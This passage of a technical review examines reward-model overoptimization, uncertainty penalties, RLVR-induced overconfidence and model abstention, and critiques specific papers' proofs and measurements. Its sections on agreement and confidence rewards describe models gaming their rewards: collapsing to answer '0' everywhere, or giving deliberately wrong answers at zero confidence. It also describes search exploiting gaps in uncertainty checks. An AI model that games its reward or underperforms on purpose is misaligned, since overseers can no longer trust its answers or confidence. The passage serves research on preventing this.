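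BigBench-Hard shows both the strength of the method and a difficulty with it. The reward model's accuracy was at most 17.3% for any number of candidates, including one, so an answer picked at random would have been right at most about that often. With 512 candidates, its accuracy was far lower. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Adding the reward model's score back halved the accuracy, and accuracy with the combined score fell 7.5 points from its peak. The right λ therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is, which the designer would have to learn from questions with known answers.

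Two examples suggest that some of the gain may come from the predictor detecting whether answers follow the expected format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved this answer, which ignored the instructions on format, to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Detecting format would help less on tasks where bad answers are as neatly formatted as good ones.

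The choice of features also mattered. When the predictor learned to copy a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates reached at most 74.9%. A designer can't judge the detector by how well it fits its training data. Larger predictors fitted the reward model's features much better but gave slightly lower accuracy, because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers well.

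Yu and his co-authors also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear model. They assume that the reward model is correct about the features that determine quality and errs only in out-of-distribution directions, so every error comes with a sign of unfamiliarity. The theorem doesn't cover familiar-looking answers that the reward model overrates.

### Can caution in training backfire?

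Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative training led to more reward hacking later. They implement pessimism as a penalty, with strength β, for straying from a starting model. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data, with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on the average score of three small reward models, while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K.

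Damage at each point in time was the reward score divided by its starting value, minus the accuracy divided by its starting value, with negative differences counted as zero. Summed over time, the damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with β.

Their explanation is that conservative training reduces the variety of the model's answers, the remaining answers fall where the reward models disagree, and reinforcement learning exploits the disagreement. Their measurements support only part of this explanation.

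| Proposed cause | What they measured as β rose |
|---|---|
| The model's answers become less varied | Entropy, a measure of variety, stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning narrows the conservative model further | The most conservative model's entropy rose slightly |
| Answers move away from the reward models' training data | The average distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163 |
| The reward models disagree more | Disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09 |

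Disagreement rose, but by only 3% between the second and third models, while the measured damage more than tripled. The paper also states as a proposition that entropy falls as β rises, but its proof reaches the opposite conclusion and omits a term that depends on the starting model. With that term included, entropy can move in either direction.

The damage measure may have produced the pattern. The gap was negative most of the time, and for the least conservative model it reached −3 million. A number that large requires a starting value close to zero. The formula adds a constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero. If a model got nothing right in its first evaluation and 36% right later, its accuracy ratio would be 0.36 divided by that constant, or 3 million. The gap would then be hugely negative whenever the model answered anything correctly, and the total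 would ignore those periods. The least conservative model's low total may reflect this rather than less hacking.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Sahoo and his co-authors also used β to scale a penalty in the reinforcement learning phase, so the three runs differed in both phases. And three unrelated numbers will rise in order by chance one time in six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a paradox. It is still reasonable to doubt that a cautious start makes a flawed reward model safe to optimize later.

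### Does the optimizer also act on the penalty?

A search that tries to keep estimated uncertainty low will favor options whose uncertainty is underestimated, whereas a search that ignores the estimate can run into its errors only by chance. Suppose 1% of possible answers are exploits, which a reward model overrates by the same large amount. If an uncertainty check flags 99% of the exploits and no ordinary answers, then 1 in 10,000 possible answers is an exploit that the check misses.

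One agent picks the answer with the highest reward, then runs the check and hands over to a person if the check flags that answer. Another agent subtracts a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer, large enough to rule it out, and picks the remaining answer with the highest reward.

| Candidates | First agent hands over | First agent acts on an exploit | Second agent acts on an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
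| 10 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The first agent stays fairly safe but gains little from a large search, because it nearly always has to hand over. The second agent never hands over, and it benefits from searching until the search is large enough to find the exploits that the check misses. The first agent's 1% also depends on the check's failures being unrelated to the size of the reward model's errors. If the check tends to miss the most overrated answers, the first agent will do worse too.

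Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five judges, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. If the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, about 1 answer in 57 will by chance show less than a tenth of its true variance. A search on the penalized score will favor these answers.

Two of the experiments didn't use the uncertainty estimate in optimization. Sahoo and colleagues measured disagreement among their reward models but trained on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on how confident four different language models, including itself, were on average that its solutions were correct. That average kept rising after accuracy on GSM8K had begun to fall. These results show that averaging alone isn't enough, but neither experiment tested an uncertainty penalty.

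In best-of-N selection on a penalized score, the optimizer acts on the estimate, but only by choosing among answers from a fixed model. Yu and colleagues tested this with up to 512 candidates. In the example above, a set of that size would contain an undetected exploit 5% of the time, so their success is weak evidence that a penalty would withstand much larger searches. Coste and colleagues used up to 12,500 candidates, and a set that large would contain an undetected exploit 71% of the time. Their experiments are stronger evidence that a penalty can survive selection, although the gold model was artificial.

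Afrin and Shihab also give a guarantee for selection that covers any scoring rule fixed in advance, including a penalized one. It requires bounded scores and errors, and two suitable reference measures of quality. On GSM8K, with 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee held but was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

Training on a penalized score puts the most pressure on the uncertainty estimate, because the model can learn to write answers that exploit both the reward and the uncertainty measure. Coste and his co-authors needed a second penalty in this case. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also trained language models this way and report less overoptimization in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They used an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its members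 share most of their parameters, but found the members too alike to measure uncertainty well until they added a training term that pushed them apart. The method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes answers whose internal representations are far from typical ones. Like caution, it depends on bad answers looking unusual.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simple simulated worlds with a method that measures uncertainty by disagreement among value estimates and among simulated annotators. The method assumes that the expected size of the reward's error is bounded by an increasing function of the measured uncertainty. A large error shared by every estimator and annotator violates this assumption unless the bound is already large at zero uncertainty,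 in which case low uncertainty does not rule out a large error.

Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors still average zero and have equally light tails, given everything the search has seen. They warn that this condition can fail when the model is trained against the judges. If a model learns that the judges overrate lists and writes more of them, the errors on its next answers will no longer average zero.

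## How does training make language models confident in wrong answers?

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace a reward model with an automatic check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each question several times, a program compares the answers with a key or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Wrong answers get no reward, so this check is much harder to exploit than a reward model. However, the reward does not depend on how confident the model was in its answer.

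### What happens to confidence under RLVR?

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly and also states its confidence. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's average reward is 0.4 whether it states 40% or 99%. This reward can't correct misplaced confidence because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence, but that doesn't yet explain why confidence would rise.

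In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, while they trained it on math problems. They used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote, and also by asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 after its answer.

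Average confidence by the first measure rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper defines this measure as the product of all the token probabilities, but a 500-token solution would then need a typical token probability of 99.97% to score 0.88, so the figures probably come from some kind of average instead.

Ma and his co-authors measured overconfidence by counting calibration error only in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks. Its last row is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

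| | Token probabilities, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence measure | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The evidence that RLVR increases overconfidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The overconfidence measure rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. The ordinary calibration error fell for both, mainly because accuracy rose toward confidence that was already high. The printed formula for the overconfidence measure adds up only some of the terms in the calibration error, so the measure can't exceed that error, yet after training it is 0.362 and the calibration error is 0.248. The paper may have averaged over only the overconfident bins.

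The measure in the last row matters more for a handover rule, and it got worse for both kinds of confidence. After training, the model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance, so no threshold can make that signal useful.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with the same model and stated confidence. After RLVR on math problems, calibration error fell slightly on math, from 34.4% to 31.5%, but rose on trivia and other general reasoning tasks, from 46.9% to 51.5%. Separation on math rose by about a point in their runs, so the loss of separation may depend on details of training.

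### Does a reward for correctness force certainty?

Ma and his co-authors argue that overconfidence follows from the reward itself. In Proposition 4.1, they state that for a single question, any solution with the highest possible accuracy puts all its probability on one correct response, unless the designers add a term that rewards variety.

This is false as stated. If a model can solve a problem by algebra or by geometry and uses each method half the time, it is always right, and no other policy scores higher. According to the paper's appendix, every distribution over correct responses is optimal. The proof then covers only distributions that give one response all the probability. It shows that some optimal policy has this form, but not that training will find that policy.

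An argument about training has to follow the updates. Suppose the model gives solution A with probability 30%, solution B with probability 10% and a wrong answer otherwise, and A and B are both correct. These probabilities are the softmax of a score for each response. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the score of response i changes at the rate

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where π_i is its probability, r_i its reward and J the average reward. A and B earn the same reward, but A's score rises three times as fast because A comes up three times as often. If we follow these updates until accuracy reaches 99%, A has a probability of 95% and B has 4%. Their ratio has gone from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1, and it keeps growing.

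This kind of training concentrates on one response, but that result depends on the update rule. The natural gradient, a standard alternative that rescales each step, keeps the ratio of A to B at 3 to 1. Practical algorithms such as GRPO estimate their updates from a few samples, so the simple case is only a rough guide to what they will do.

In the example, near-certainty is also justified, because A is right. Overconfidence arises only if the certainty carries over to questions that the model gets wrong. Ma and his co-authors reason that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a model that is almost certain on its training questions will be almost certain on similar ones, where the answer may be different. This is plausible and fits the rise in error that Wang and colleagues found outside mathematics, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

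### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

An obvious remedy is to add calibration to the training objective. Ma and his co-authors argue that this causes a conflict. They write R for whether a response is right (1 or 0), φ for the confidence attached to it, and ℓ for a loss that compares average confidence c with average accuracy. They then multiply the direction that improves accuracy by the direction that improves calibration:

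$$\langle \nabla\,\text{accuracy},\ \nabla\,\text{calibration}\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

A negative result means that a small step toward one goal is a step away from the other. The result is negative assuming that the model is overconfident, which makes ∂ℓ/∂c positive, and that it tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, which makes the covariance positive.

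For example, suppose half of a model's responses are assertive, with a confidence of 0.9, and 60% of them are right. The other half are hesitant, with a confidence of 0.5, and 20% are right. Average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.40. Training could lower average confidence by making assertive responses rarer. If their share falls to 40%, average confidence falls to 0.66, but accuracy also falls, to 0.36, because the model uses its more accurate style less often.

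The example also exposes a weakness in the proof, which treats accuracy as a fixed target when it works out the calibration step. Judged against the old accuracy of 0.40, the gap has narrowed from 0.30 to 0.26. Judged against the new accuracy, it is still 0.30, so the step has gained nothing. If we use a squared loss and let the target move, the product becomes

$$-2\,(C-A)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)-\mathrm{Var}(R)\bigr]$$

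where C is average confidence and A is accuracy. Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance of R. For an overconfident model the product is therefore never negative, and the conflict disappears. It remains only for a training rule that treats measured accuracy as a constant.

The experiments don't settle whether there is a trade-off in practice. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues that adds a calibration term to the reward, had an average accuracy of 56.5%, against 60.4% for plain RLVR. A fairer comparison is with plain RLVR when the model also had to state its confidence, which lowered its accuracy to 57.4%. Wang and colleagues found RLCR slightly more accurate than plain RLVR on math, at 65.3% against 64.2%.

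### When the reward is agreement

RLVR needs answer keys, which are expensive. Some researchers instead reward a model for giving consistent answers or for being confident, so training directly optimizes the signal that a handover rule would use.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter math model write 32 answers to each question and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training with the answer key. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on contest problems it hadn't trained on. On the third set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the self-assigned reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of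 the question.

If a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, its best possible policy is to give the same answer every time. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that answering "0" to every math problem would fool a majority vote. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, then observed this behavior in a 3-billion-parameter model they trained on science questions. In the two responses they print, about a sucrose solution and a moment of inertia, the reasoning reaches the correct result (68.4 grams in the first), but the final answer is 0. Both responses earned full reward because every attempt agreed on 0.

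Collapse is easy to notice, but agreement training can make confidence less reliable earlier, while accuracy is still improving. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right and makes up 60% of its attempts. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong and makes up 50%, while the right answer makes up 20%. Its accuracy is 48%, and a rule that hands over any question with less than 55% agreement would catch exactly those 30. If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 70%, but agreement is now 100% on every question, so the rule catches none of the 30 it gets wrong.

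### When is confidence a useful reward?

Rewards for confidence do produce real gains. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded six models for low entropy, which means concentrating their probability on few possible next tokens. To check that the models weren't just learning to put answers in the expected format, they trained other copies with a reward for format alone. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

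| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Low-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (high-school contest) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME (harder contest) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

On most benchmarks, they trained and tested on the same questions, without showing the model the answers. Only GSM8K used different questions for training and testing, and there the low-entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of the six models. The table is therefore better evidence that a model can sharpen its answers to the questions it trained on than that it has learned to reason better in general.

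Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, got similar results with "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. After training on competition math, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained with answer keys. Its score on one programming benchmark also rose, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with answer keys produced no gain on that benchmark.

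Rahman and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their longer runs, rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting gave lasting gains only to models with extra pretraining in mathematics. A small Llama model learned from majority votes after training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions.

These results are consistent with each other if confidence is useful as long as it tracks correctness on the training questions. It tracks correctness more often in a model that already knows the subject, because that model's most common answer is usually right. Optimization weakens this link, so a developer needs some labeled questions to decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues recommend a small validation set for this. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can "fail catastrophically" if a model is confidently wrong.

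Other researchers try to make collapse harder to reach. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions of a method that rewards an answer for matching a majority answer. The first uses the majority answer to a rephrased version of the question, and the second uses the majority answer of a slowly updated copy of the model. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the first version reached 93.7% on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting, and training stayed stable. But a model that answers 0 to everything would still get full reward, because it also answers 0 to every rephrased question.

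*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes scoring the reasoning as well. A response scores higher if its intermediate steps already favor its own final answer over the answers of other attempts. This might catch a response whose reasoning leads to 68.4 but whose final answer is 0, if some other attempt answered 68.4. If every attempt answered 0, the method has no other answer to compare and misses the error, just as an ensemble of judges does when they all agree on a wrong answer.

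### Paying for honest confidence

If developers have answer keys, they can also score the confidence. The Brier score penalizes a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

$$p\,(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2 = p\,(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only if it states p. Suppose p is 70%:

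| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A scoring rule with this property, that honesty gives the best average score, is called proper. RLCR combines it with the reward for correctness:

$$\text{reward} = z - (c-z)^2$$

In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.139, compared with 0.372 for plain RLVR with stated confidence.

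The correctness term is essential. If developers rewarded calibration alone, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average by trying and stating 70%. It would lose nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The balance between the two terms decides whether it pays:

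| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance of being right | Honest attempt, 70% chance | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |

If the Brier score counts double, the model does best by trying to answer the questions it will probably get right and giving up on the rest. Tan and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about a set of documents, after removing some of the documents. The table shows the model's accuracy.

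| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty on one math dataset but did hardly any damage on another, so a developer who tested it only on the second would have missed the problem.

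### Which rewards can't a model game?

Tan and colleagues give general conditions. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model can't profit from dishonesty or from deliberate errors if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f \ge g \text{ as } c \to 0$$

The first condition ensures that stating p is at least as good as stating anything else. It also means that f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, so the gap between them is smallest near zero confidence. The second condition therefore guarantees that, at any given confidence, a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one. An honest model's average reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so becoming more accurate never lowers its average reward. If the Brier score has weight k, the gap near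 zero confidence is 1 − k, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1.

A reward for correctness alone also meets these conditions, because f is always 1 and g is always 0. This reward gives no advantage to deliberately wrong answers or to honestly reported confidence. A reward strictly favors honest confidence only if the first expression is below zero. In the experiments, models trained for correctness alone were generally the most overconfident.

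Developers can also penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of Tan and colleagues' reward functions gives c, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers its average reward by 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Under the Brier score, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. A model that can't judge its chances exactly would then tend to understate its confidence, which is the safer error for an agent that is supposed to defer. Accuracy was mostly similar to training for correctness alone, but on the math dataset where the doubled Brier score had failed, it fell from 53% to 33% on easy problems.

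### Separating the answer from the confidence

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues train the two parts of a response separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. They reward the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for calibration. A deliberately wrong answer therefore earns no extra reward for the tokens that contain it, although the same network still produces both parts.

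This method reduced the average calibration error from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128, with an accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as with plain RLVR. RLCR had a nearly as low calibration error of 0.139 but an accuracy of 56.5%, so the method's clearer advantage over RLCR is in accuracy.

The confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the share of attempts at the question that were right and the result of this attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Tan and colleagues point out that this reward isn't a proper score. Suppose 70% of attempts are right and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average distance is smallest at the more common target, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating 85%, which is 15 points too high. If only 30% of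 attempts are right, it does best by stating 15%, which is too low.

The method's low calibration error shows that an improper reward can still work well in practice. If the target were only the share of correct attempts, honest reporting would be the best strategy in this example, yet that variant had a higher calibration error, 0.209. Incentives determine where perfect training would end up, but these runs lasted only about 120 steps.

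### Do the gains survive on other subjects?

Wang and colleagues trained models on math alone with several of these methods, then tested them on eight math benchmarks and eight benchmarks from other areas, such as trivia and reading comprehension. They also introduced CalibSFT, an extra stage before reinforcement learning.

| Training | Calibration error on math | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|
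| None | 34.4% | 46.9% |
| RLVR | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| RLCR | 14.5% | 31.2% |
| Separate objectives | 12.2% | 32.4% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| CalibSFT, then separate objectives | 10.4% | 17.3% |

On subjects other than math, every calibration method still had lower calibration error than plain RLVR, but much higher error than it had on math. As with the image classifiers tested on distorted photographs, good calibration on familiar inputs didn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

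Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the confidence values a model outputs before reinforcement learning starts. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model outputs, and the update for each value is proportional to how often the model outputs it. If a model outputs 95% in 99 cases out of 100, it gets very little feedback on any other value. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard math benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10 points lower.

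CalibSFT therefore first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. It samples 50 attempts at each question, labels them with suitable confidence values, and fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of examples for each value. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong attempts, but the training doesn't reward it for imitating their reasoning. This roughly halved the error on other subjects for both methods, but on those subjects the model still gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 71% to 73% of the time.

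These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and questions with known answers. Calibration rewards are harder to apply to doubt about what people want, because the outcome z must then come from a human rater or a reward model. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may distort the confidence a model learns. For example, if raters approve 90% of answers that contain lists, but only 60% of answers with lists are good, the Brier score rewards the model for stating 90%, which is 30 points too high. A calibration test that relies on the same raters would show no error.

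## Do models abstain or ask for help when they should?

A model with well-calibrated confidence can still answer when it should abstain, because it also has to weigh that confidence against how harmful a mistake would be. Many models do this badly, and the tests developers use to compare them often reward answering even when they should abstain.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect an answer to earn

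$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the threshold for answering. Chow's abstention rule is the same rule on a different scale, with 1 − t as the penalty for declining.

If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is right 60% of the time should abstain. But if the model is 90% confident, its expected score for answering, calculated from that confidence, is 0.6 points, while its actual average is −0.6. The table shows this model's results at other thresholds.

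| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | What the model expects | What it earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| 0.95 | 19 | It abstains | 0 |

Overconfidence does the most damage when the threshold is just below the model's confidence. Underconfidence also loses points. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident abstains at t = 0.75 and gives up 0.6 points per question.

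### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models in effect set t to zero. A wrong answer then scores no lower than "I don't know", so even a wild guess is worth making. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The grader accepts at least one response, so some response has a positive chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none.

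Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, and the second guesses and gets 3 of them right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the first model scores 70 points and the second scores 73. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first model still scores 70, but the second scores 73 − 3 × 27, or −8.

Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which rates answers from 1 to 10, gives partial credit but may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. The researchers doubt that extra tests for made-up facts will help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

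Their remedy is to state the threshold, t, in the instructions of existing tests, so that the model knows the penalty for a mistake. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) The best policy at every threshold is then to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds t. Researchers can check whether a model follows this policy by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking it how confident it is.

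The theorem is about what scores best on a test. It doesn't show that developers' efforts to raise leaderboard scores teach models to guess, though that seems plausible, especially since reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward applies the same grading during training. The proposal also covers only part of what a deferring agent needs. Kalai and his co-authors don't count it as an error when a model misunderstands the user, for example by answering a question about phones correctly for cellphones when the user meant landlines.

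### Do models respond to a stated threshold?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the Kalai paper tested the proposal on four leading models. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

Moon then tested whether models respond to the threshold or merely to the mention of abstaining. The test used 500 trivia questions and twelve saved versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule, while others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

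| Change to the prompt | Effect on the average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Adding the line, with t at 0.75 | Rises from 20% to 91% |
| Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, with the line | Falls by 0.8 points |
| Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, without the line | Falls by 5.5 points |

The extra line had a very large effect, and the threshold had almost none. In one of the twelve versions, the decisions on 40% of the questions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of the chance of being right. An example is abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

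Poor confidence estimates don't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, so they only had to compare the probability with the threshold set by the rule. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly at it. Better calibration wouldn't help a model that doesn't compare its confidence with the threshold.

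A program outside the model can make the comparison instead. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, for the probability that its own answer was correct, adjusted that probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold in code, so raising t could never increase the number of answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 0.5 when Moon fitted the adjustment to the test questions themselves. It did worse than the prompt at t = 0.75 when Moon fitted the adjustment to one collection of trivia and applied it to another. The code enforced the threshold correctly, but the adjustment didn't carry over to the new questions.

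Larger models seem to respond more to instructions about when to abstain, though not accurately. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, told to answer if it was at least 10% confident, abstained on 47% of questions. Training can help if the penalty for errors is fixed in advance. Moon also reviews work by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded weakly to it, while models that were each trained for one penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high.

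### Questions that have no answer

Some questions call for abstention however much a model knows. If a dog owner says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, a model can't work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that no model should answer outright. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others lack essential details, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The benchmark also includes math and science problems made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

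The study tested 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025, using another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The models did well on questions with no known answer but struggled with the other kinds. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

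Kirichenko and her co-authors compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training cut appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Abstention got worse even in math and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then gave a definite answer.

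Kirichenko and her co-authors also compared Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. Imitating good answers and then learning from human preferences both improved abstention in most scenarios, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced it. They suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers affects how a model handles questions that have none. This fits the grading argument, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training questions.

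When one reasoning model could think for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable math problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt, even when the final answer didn't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model do so when they should, without causing many more needless abstentions.

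### Are current models better?

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question offered four answers and an option to abstain. In one version, one of the four answers was correct, and in a second version, a wrong answer replaced it.

When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time and the Claude models 36% to 49%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

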